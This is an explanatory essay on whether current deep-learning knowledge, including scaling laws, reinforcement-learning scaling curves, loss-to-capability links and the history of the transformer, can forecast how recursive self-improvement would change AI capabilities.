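# Can Present Knowledge of Deep Learning Forecast What Recursive Self-Improvement Would Do to AI Capabilities?

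## What would it take to forecast the effect of AI improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it became practical only in the last few years, when AI companies began giving their own programming and research work to their models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company's staff merged. Forecasters want to know how far and how fast such a loop could raise what AI can do. Much of the argument is about gains on existing hardware, where the stock of AI chips stays fixed and every improvement has to come from software and data. Nobody can run that experiment in advance, so a forecast has to rely on what researchers already know about deep learning, the method behind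 current AI, in which a large network of adjustable numbers gains its abilities through training.

### How developers make a language model

A language model's architecture is the plan by which its network turns text into a prediction of what comes next. All current frontier models use an architecture called the transformer. Developers pretrain the network on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of one. An optimiser, which is a rule for adjusting the network's numbers, then changes them slightly to make the true next token more probable.

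Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave that token a probability of 1/8, the loss on it is ln 8, or about 2.08. Better predictions give a lower loss, so a probability of 1/4 gives about 1.39. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of model size, data and compute for a fixed training recipe.

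After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks and strengthen whatever led to success. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the form behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and further training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. This method requires answers that a machine can check. Salvaggio accepts that the gains in code are real but doubts that they extend to the rest of what an AI would need to improve itself.

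Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Experiment compute is the computing power developers spend on trial runs that never become a released model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when the same result takes half the operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year, for a model that is tiny by present standards.

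Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If this year's training methods are twice as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^26 operations has the same effective compute as a run of 2 × 10^26 operations with last year's methods. Forecasters can therefore measure the gains from better algorithms and bigger clusters on the same scale.

None of these quantities measures what a model can do for anybody. Forecasters often measure that with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The calculation estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so forecasters can compare models that took different tests. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calibration, but they concede that both it and the other common measure they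 name, METR's time horizon, have flaws. The time horizon tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

### The idea and its rival definitions

Good (1965) gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement", faster circuits and the ease of adding hardware among the reasons AI might pass the human level quickly.

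Yudkowsky made the claim more exact in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in December 2008. He imagined an AI whose task is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one and work on the next problem with a better mind. Human inventors cannot do this, since science and farming left the human brain as it was. Yudkowsky also gave two cases where self-improvement stops. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) can optimise its own code once and run perhaps 50% faster, but it never improves again. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few rounds of useful changes and then stalled.

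Yudkowsky expected a real self-improving AI either to flatline like these or to blow up, with only a narrow path between, and compared the situation to a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies away; at 1.0006 it grows. Over 10,000 generations, this difference of roughly a tenth of one per cent makes the first pile shrink about 400-fold and the second grow about 400-fold. A forecaster who had measured the multiplication factor to within one per cent could not tell which would happen. Given this sensitivity, Yudkowsky gave up a day later on mathematics that would "predict quantitatively" the course of such a takeoff, and kept only the qualitative prediction. The economist Robin Hanson replied that theories about distant events should first prove useful on nearby ones, where people can check them. Few nearby cases existed in 2008, but many do now, and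 they make up most of the evidence on the question.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) no longer has a single agreed meaning. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects more than two dozen works on the subject, from Good onwards, that use various competing terms. In a separate note, researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, found that people agree RSI refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

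Some people count any feedback from AI into AI development as RSI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors, which already happens. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and defined RSI as this process. A month later, Anthropic's essay reserved the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said nobody had reached that point. The technology had hardly changed in between. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped write the June essay, has since used both senses, calling it "maximalist" RSI when the AI designs its successor alone and "prosaic" RSI when productivity at the AI labs compounds.

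Others put the bar at feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert requires a closed loop in which each generation of models yields bigger improvements than the last and no friction builds up. Lambert thinks that models will become central to AI development but that friction will still keep progress closer to linear, which is why the title calls self-improvement "lossy". Growth can meet this bar without being an explosion in the mathematical sense, which means reaching infinity at a finite date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a whole class of curves that rise faster than any exponential but never do this.

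Full autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. Progress might slow even when an AI designs its successors with no human help, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, while a lab full of people might speed up year after year because its tools keep improving. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid RSI as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up even though human labour and compute do not grow. It is usually called a software intelligence explosion when better software alone drives it, on existing hardware. The loose definition of RSI is probably the most useful one for a forecaster, because it leaves the strength of the feedback as a number to estimate.

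### What an AI can improve

A self-improvement method is any single technique by which an AI improves AI. The published ones fall into about five kinds, with blurred edges.

Faster code does the same calculations on the same chips in less time. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But such speed-ups are limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that if kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip, already work at 50% efficiency, improving them can at most double their speed. A 52-fold gain implies that the starting program was very inefficient, and the code behind a frontier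 training run presumably has far less room for improvement.

New architectures and optimisers change how the network learns. An informal public contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 to a set loss shows what they can add. In early 2024 this took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and a year later contributors had cut the time to 3 minutes, according to a LessWrong post quoted in *Recursive self-improvement*, by the investment blogger metacriticcapital. The changes included a new optimiser called Muon, as well as some that count as faster code, such as low-precision arithmetic in one part of the network. The contributors were mostly people, but an AI that invented a similar optimiser would be doing the same job.

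Better data and training environments give the model more to learn from. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys several systems, including Absolute Zero, in which a model invents reasoning tasks and a program verifies them by executing code, so the supply of tasks does not depend on human authors. A related method, which Absolute Zero also uses to some extent, is to train a model on its own outputs. In STaR, for example, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and developers train the model on those before starting another round.

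The last kind changes the software around the network and leaves the network itself unchanged. Engineers call this software a harness, and it consists of workflows, memory, tools and the controls that connect them. SWE-agent is a harness that gives a model commands for inspecting, editing and testing a whole code repository, so the model can repair software too large to fit into a single answer. People designed SWE-agent, but a model that can write code can also rewrite a harness, because a harness is ordinary code.

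Liu and colleagues put all of this into one formula:

X^(k+1) = I^(k)(X^(k); Φ^(k))

Here X is the thing being improved at version k, Φ is the feedback on how well it works, and I is the improver, the procedure that proposes changes and decides which to keep. A system can go through many rounds with the same improver, getting better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. RSI, as Liu and colleagues define it, requires that the improver also improve.

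### Five links from a discovery to the next one

Forecasting how a method will affect the pace of AI progress requires five numbers. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an AI research agent is looking for a better optimiser.

The first link is whether it will find one. The forecaster puts the chance at 50% within the year, with little to base this on. According to Anthropic's essay, most progress is incremental and suits today's models well, while ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart. Salvaggio cites a 2026 experiment in which AI agents were asked to answer research questions taken from unpublished human papers. The agents built the experimental setups competently but kept pursuing approaches that were obviously not working.

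The second link is the gain in small tests. The optimiser raises algorithmic efficiency by 40% on a model that takes an hour to train. This gain is easy to measure because anyone with a few chips can repeat the run.

The third link is how much of the gain remains in the largest training runs. The forecaster guesses half, which leaves 20%. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit changes with the size of the run, so small tests misstate their value. Anthropic reports a similar problem in a different kind of research, on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Its agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Small tests may also understate some improvements.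 Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency has grown 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

Link four converts efficiency into capability. With training compute unchanged, a 20% gain in efficiency is a 20% gain in effective compute. If each 1% gain adds 0.05 points on the ECI, the new model scores one point higher. Cunningham and colleagues note that the "narrow" capabilities useful for improving algorithms may rise without the "broad" ones that the wider economy pays for. A single index such as the ECI can fail to distinguish the two.

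The fifth link is how much the more capable model speeds up the search for the next improvement. Suppose each one-point gain on the ECI makes research 8% faster. METR's researchers consider this the most uncertain relationship in their model. The speedup depends on how the human staff use the model's help and whether the lab has enough compute to run experiments on the extra ideas.

The optimiser's expected effect on the pace of research is the product of the five estimates, 0.5 × 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 8, or 4%. If every estimate were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 32.

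| Link | Each number half as large | Forecaster's estimate | Each number twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery within a year | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Efficiency gain in small tests | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of the gain left at full scale | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| ECI points per 1% of effective compute | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Expected speed-up of research | 0.125% | 4% | 128% |

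Five doublings make 32, so the true answer could be 32 times the forecast or a thirty-second of it. At the bottom of that range the optimiser is a rounding error, and at the top it more than doubles the speed of research. (Percentages multiply this neatly only while they are small. Logarithms would bring the top figure down somewhat.)

A 32-fold error is the worst case. If each estimate were equally likely to be twice too high or twice too low, independently of the others, the errors would mostly cancel. The forecast would be off by a factor of two about 63% of the time, by a factor of eight 31% of the time, and by a factor of 32 only 6% of the time. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a forecaster who overestimates the models will tend to do so at every link.

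Labs try thousands of ideas, so AI progress does not depend on any one optimiser, and the luck of individual discoveries averages out. Errors in the last two links, from effective compute to capability and from capability to research speed, do not average out, because the same conversions apply to every method. A factor-of-two error there changes the whole forecast by a factor of two, however many methods it includes. The third link is similar to the extent that small tests mislead in a consistent direction. Faster research this year also raises the chance of discovery next year, so a mistaken conversion rate enters the calculation again.

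## What can scaling laws predict?

Scaling laws are the best-tested forecasting tool in deep learning, and developers often use them to predict a model's pretraining loss before starting a large run. Forecasting RSI requires that prediction, along with predictions of how an untried recipe would perform and what a lower loss would let a model do. Scaling laws are much weaker at predicting the last two.

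### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its size, its data and its compute, over several orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying an input by a fixed factor always shrinks the output by a fixed proportion, so researchers can measure the trend on cheap models and extend it to expensive ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

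L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test their conclusions. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers can't derive the five constants from theory, so they find them by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

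In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With these constants, its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or 1.974. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would cut the parameter penalty to 0.0366 and the data penalty to 0.0324, for a loss of 1.886. Ten times the parameters alone would leave the data penalty at 0.0752 and reduce the loss only to 1.929.

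| Training run | Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, refitted constants | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 700 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 | 1.929 | 1.875 |
| 7 trillion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 100 | 1.909 | 1.854 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 100 | 1.886 | 1.806 |
| Unlimited parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.836 |

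The second column gives compute as roughly 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. The table shows how a shortage of data limits the gains from compute. A lab that used 100 times Chinchilla's compute by adding only parameters would reach a loss of 1.909. If it could expand the data as well, it would reach the same loss with about 20 times Chinchilla's compute. Even an infinitely large network trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would reach only 1.892, a loss that balanced growth in parameters and data reaches at about 62 times Chinchilla's compute. On existing hardware, faster code can therefore lower the loss only so far unless the AI also finds more useful data or a way to learn more from each token.

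Developers can train on the same text several times. To account for this, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) replaces D in the formula with an effective amount of data, in which repeated tokens count for less than fresh ones. The adapted formula assumes that loss on unseen text never rises, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that in practice it does.

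### Two corrections to the law

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget. More parameters leave fewer operations for data, and the loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Chinchilla comes close, with 0.0283 on the left and 0.0275 on the right. Since α and β are nearly equal, N and D should grow at about the same rate, and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. (Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more data than this, because it is cheaper to run afterwards.)

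The 2020 paper had instead recommended growing the model much faster than the data. For two years this was the best available scaling law, and it favoured networks too large for their data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to measurements taken early in training, before the models had converged. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind tested their own advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the company's 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

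The Chinchilla constants then needed correcting too. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that the best N grows as compute to the power of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors over the runs instead of adding them. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the fit with 115 points decoded from the original figure and finds an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times wider than the one Hoffmann's team reported. The main finding, that parameters and data should grow together, still holds. But the two sets of constants in the table, though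 they come from largely the same experiments, give losses that differ by 0.053 at Chinchilla's size and by 0.080 at 100 times its compute.

### Extrapolating to larger runs

The best-known successful extrapolation is the prediction of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the models had not seen in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted the loss shortly after GPT-4's training run began. OpenAI still uses this test. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a later model, quotes OpenAI staff joking that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

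Later tests with public data were less encouraging. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts larger runs poorly and does worse as the gap in compute widens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found that one reason is that many different sets of constants fit the small runs equally well but give different predictions at larger scales. In four published collections of runs, they searched for every fit at least as good as the one from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training run, the most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

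This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result as much as it seems to. OpenAI kept to one recipe and fitted a simple curve in compute alone, with three constants where the Chinchilla formula has five. It also only needed to predict the loss. At large scale the loss curve is so flat that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. With the refitted constants, at 100 times Chinchilla's compute, an error of 0.01 in the loss (about half a per cent) is equivalent to more than a factor of two in compute. Someone forecasting RSI usually estimates either what a gain in efficiency is worth or how much efficiency it would take to reach a target. Of these, the second calculation goes badly wrong, because it turns small errors in loss into large errors in compute.

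### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining scaling laws don't cover the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that the performance of OpenAI's o3 model kept improving with more reinforcement learning compute, through another tenfold increase. This is encouraging, but a forecast requires a curve that relates performance to compute.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) looking for one. In their notation, slightly simplified here, the curve is

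R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute. R₀ is the share it solves at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and b sets the steepness of the curve. Khatri and colleagues measured b at about 2 for their best recipe. With that value, doubling the compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again brings it to 94%. The curve is S-shaped, and it is bounded because the share of problems solved cannot exceed 100%.

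To test it, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. On a larger model, they extended a fit from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These extrapolations are by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of ten thousand to predict GPT-4's loss. The test and training problems also came from the same collection of maths problems, which makes prediction easier.

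Coding and planning look harder to predict than maths. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that fitted curves predicted maths results reliably to about twice the compute, but were less reliable for coding and planning. They also gave two different models identical maths training. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. An AI company therefore could not use even an exact forecast of its model's maths gains to predict how the same training would affect its planning.

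The longest extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, and predicted their performance at up to 100 times the compute. But in part of the Craftax range, the best network got smaller as compute rose. They concluded that scaling laws do not necessarily exist for every reinforcement-learning environment.

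### A new recipe needs new runs

A scaling law describes the training recipe that produced its data. Its constants may change if the recipe changes, sometimes even in ways that look trivial. When Khatri and colleagues switched the last layer of their network to more precise arithmetic, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who had studied only the earlier runs would have forecast too low a ceiling for the new recipe, even with good data and a good fit.

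The ranking of recipes can also change with scale. In the same experiments, training on small batches of problems worked better at first, but larger batches worked better later, and some popular methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. In pretraining, Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter. Even the slope can change with the architecture, as it did when transformers replaced the older LSTM networks. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, a change that nobody could have predicted from the earlier data.

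Scaling laws are still useful for judging a new recipe once somebody has trained a series of small models with it. Researchers fit one curve to the old recipe's results and another to the new one's, then compare the two at the model size they care about. This takes far less compute than a full-scale trial, though it still uses some experiment compute. Its accuracy depends on the extrapolation, and the 14- to 146-fold ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found is far larger than the 40% efficiency gain of a hypothetical new optimiser. I expect some of the error to cancel when both recipes go through the same tests, so a comparison is probably more reliable than either curve alone.

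### From loss to capability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has supplied the clearest evidence that loss and capability can separate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, grants that loss can forecast how strong a model will be straight after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces the figures for four OpenAI models:

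| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. These losses are for OpenAI's own code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. GPT-4o and o3 predicted almost equally well, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted better than either but scored 12 points below o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores differed less, at 130, 133 and 140.

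The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so they differ a little from the public ones. Epoch AI puts o3 at about 147. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining loss would have missed the entire 22-point gain. Epoch also finds that models without this kind of reasoning training gained about 6 points a year. At that rate, 22 points would take more than three years.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, draws nearly the opposite lesson. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that pretraining creates the intelligence and other methods mostly harness it, so loss is the measure to track. Khatri and colleagues' results give this some support. Their larger model had a much higher ceiling in reinforcement learning than their 8-billion-parameter one, and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka,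 2026) also remarks that loss tracks perceived performance well. The two positions are compatible if a lower loss raises what later training can achieve, and the later training determines how much of that the model delivers. A forecast would then need the loss, a measure of the later training, and a law for how they combine. Khatri and colleagues list such a law as future work.

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know which abilities the model would have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's objection, when OpenAI published its losses, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. This is slightly overstated, since the GPT-4 report describes a successful forecast of the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems, based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute.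 But this was a narrow, well-measured skill, and the same report says that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Newer work tries to forecast benchmark scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods by backtesting, or applying each method to older data and checking its forecasts against later results. Some methods predict a score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating (a score derived from head-to-head contests), and then convert that into a benchmark score. The paper's forecasts for software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research tasks predict Elo from release date, then the benchmark score from Elo. This is reasonable while progress continues at its past pace, but it can't predict what happens if AI changes that pace, because forecasting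 from release dates assumes the pace will stay the same.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some researchers think capability can't be predicted from loss, even in principle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones abruptly did well. If abilities arrive like this, they can't be predicted from small models, and a self-improving AI could cross an important threshold without anyone predicting it.

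Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in measured ability often come from the choice of metric. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the grader gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time passes about 11% of the time. At 90% it passes 35% of the time, and at 99% it passes 90% of the time. A steady rise in accuracy per token therefore looks like a jump in the pass rate. The jump disappears on a logarithmic scale, and the GPT-4 team used the logarithm of the pass rate for their programming forecast.

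Zheng and colleagues' games directly test this reply, because the researchers scored the same agents in two ways. The average reward per game did not extrapolate to larger runs. An Elo score, based on which agent did better on each of a fixed set of game levels, rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and did extrapolate. More attempts can also reveal an ability that a single attempt misses. Before reinforcement learning, one of Cheng and colleagues' models solved 3.8% of problems on a planning task called BoxNet with a single try, but 34% with 1,024.

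A smoother metric helps only if the forecaster can convert it back into the result that matters. A company that wants an AI to complete a research project gains little if the AI gets only most of the steps right. If a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who knew the number of steps and the trend in reliability could predict when the success rate would rise. Real projects have no fixed number of steps, and a good researcher catches many mistakes, so the calculation is much harder for the abilities that would drive RSI than for a ten-token answer.

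## How well have people predicted which architectures would win?

Scaling laws describe recipes that people have already trained, but a self-improving AI would be looking for new ones. The closest evidence on how predictable new recipes are is the record of past forecasts about new designs. The transformer is the most important case.

### What a transformer does

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the standard 2017 version). It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the later steps would otherwise ignore word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of identical layers. The 2017 version had two stacks of six layers, one to process a sentence and one to generate its translation. Most language models now use only the second kind.

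Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, the network computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what kind of information a token holds, and the value is the information itself. The network multiplies a token's query with every key to get a score for each pair, then divides the scores by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

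Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

When a model processes "it" in "the cup fell and it broke", the query for "it" might score 16 against the key for "cup", 8 against "fell" and 0 against "the". With keys of length 64, the network divides these scores by 8 to get 2, 1 and 0. Counting only these three words, softmax turns the results into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two-thirds of what "it" receives comes from "cup". Without the division, "cup" would get a weight of 0.9997, and training would have trouble adjusting the weights because softmax is almost flat at such extremes.

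A layer runs several of these calculations side by side, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. A small ordinary network then processes each token's vector separately. When the model is learning to predict text, a mask keeps the calculation for each token from using later tokens, since those include the one the model has to predict.

Before 2017, the best translation systems were mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and update an internal state as they go. The calculation for token 1,000 has to wait for the 999 before it. This wastes a modern AI chip, which can do thousands of multiplications at once. Within a transformer layer, no token's result depends on another token's result from the same layer, so during training the chip can process the whole text together. (Generation is still sequential, since each new token depends on the last.)

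The network compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. For n tokens and vectors of length d, attention takes about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². With d = 512, attention takes about a seventh as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 70-token sentence, but nearly 200 times as many for a 100,000-token document. Many of the proposed successors are attempts to avoid this extra computation.

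### What the inventors claimed

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) tested the transformer mainly on translation. Its large model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating English to German. The best earlier system had scored 26.36. On English to French, the large model scored 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

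The transformer's savings in training compute were more striking than its scores. In translation into German, the small transformer beat the best earlier single network with a sixth of its training compute, and the best ensemble (several networks combined) with about 1/23. In translation into French, the large transformer beat the best ensemble with about 1/50 of its training compute, although the small one scored below every older system in the comparison. A careful reader in 2017 could therefore have estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed to train a translation system by a factor of between 6 and 50. By later estimates, its efficiency gain is also large, and grows with the size of the training run.

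"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, did not forecast what would happen if someone trained a much larger transformer on general text. Its largest model had 213 million parameters, and it noted only that bigger models were better. Its goals for future work were to try images, audio and video, which worked out well, and to make generation less sequential, which mostly has not happened. Other researchers were also trying to avoid recurrence, including with ByteNet and ConvS2S, two translation systems built on convolutions (filters that slide along the text). Someone following the field in early 2017 could reasonably have predicted that a more parallel design would replace the LSTM, without knowing which.

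Expectations grew over the next few years. 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, predicted before ChatGPT that chatbots could replace search and create trillions of dollars in value. Google declined to release his chatbot, Meena, and he left in 2021. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long expected deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s. He based this partly on the falling price of computing and partly on discoveries about the brain, which contributed little to today's language models.

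### Yudkowsky, Hanson and their scores

In a 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 was evidence against Yudkowsky's views. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was essentially a much larger version of its predecessor, and its abilities had surprised many people. Yudkowsky replied that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had recently left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction about it". Ngo also remembered the alignment researcher Paul Christiano being optimistic about language in the summer of 2018, though Ngo didn't know how far OpenAI's internal work had got by then.

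Ngo then asked Yudkowsky what he himself had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, about the abilities AI would gain on the way to human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky could not think of any predictions, and added that, on his model of the future, this was "not particularly something I am supposed to know". He gave the example of AI's next big surprise after 2014, which came in the board game Go, though self-driving cars would have been a natural guess at the time.

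This position is consistent, but it means that the theory gets little testing before the event it is about. Ngo was more willing to commit himself. He predicted that AI could master mathematics, like Go, without deep general intelligence, but that doing so would require some new techniques, which he did not specify. AI has since become very strong at mathematics, so the first part of his prediction looks right, although people still dispute how deep the models' thinking is.

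*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews about 700 pages of debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, mostly from 2008 to 2013, and scores the incidental predictions that later events could test. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local explosion in one AI's intelligence.) The scoring depends on whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been less surprised by what happened.

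| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a simulated human brain? | Simulated brain, slightly | AI | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between AI projects? | Yes | Mostly no | Hanson |
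| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Can a good architecture do without human knowledge? | No | Largely | Unclear |
| Will AI need a few big insights or many small ones? | Many small | About ten, perhaps fewer | Leans to Hanson |

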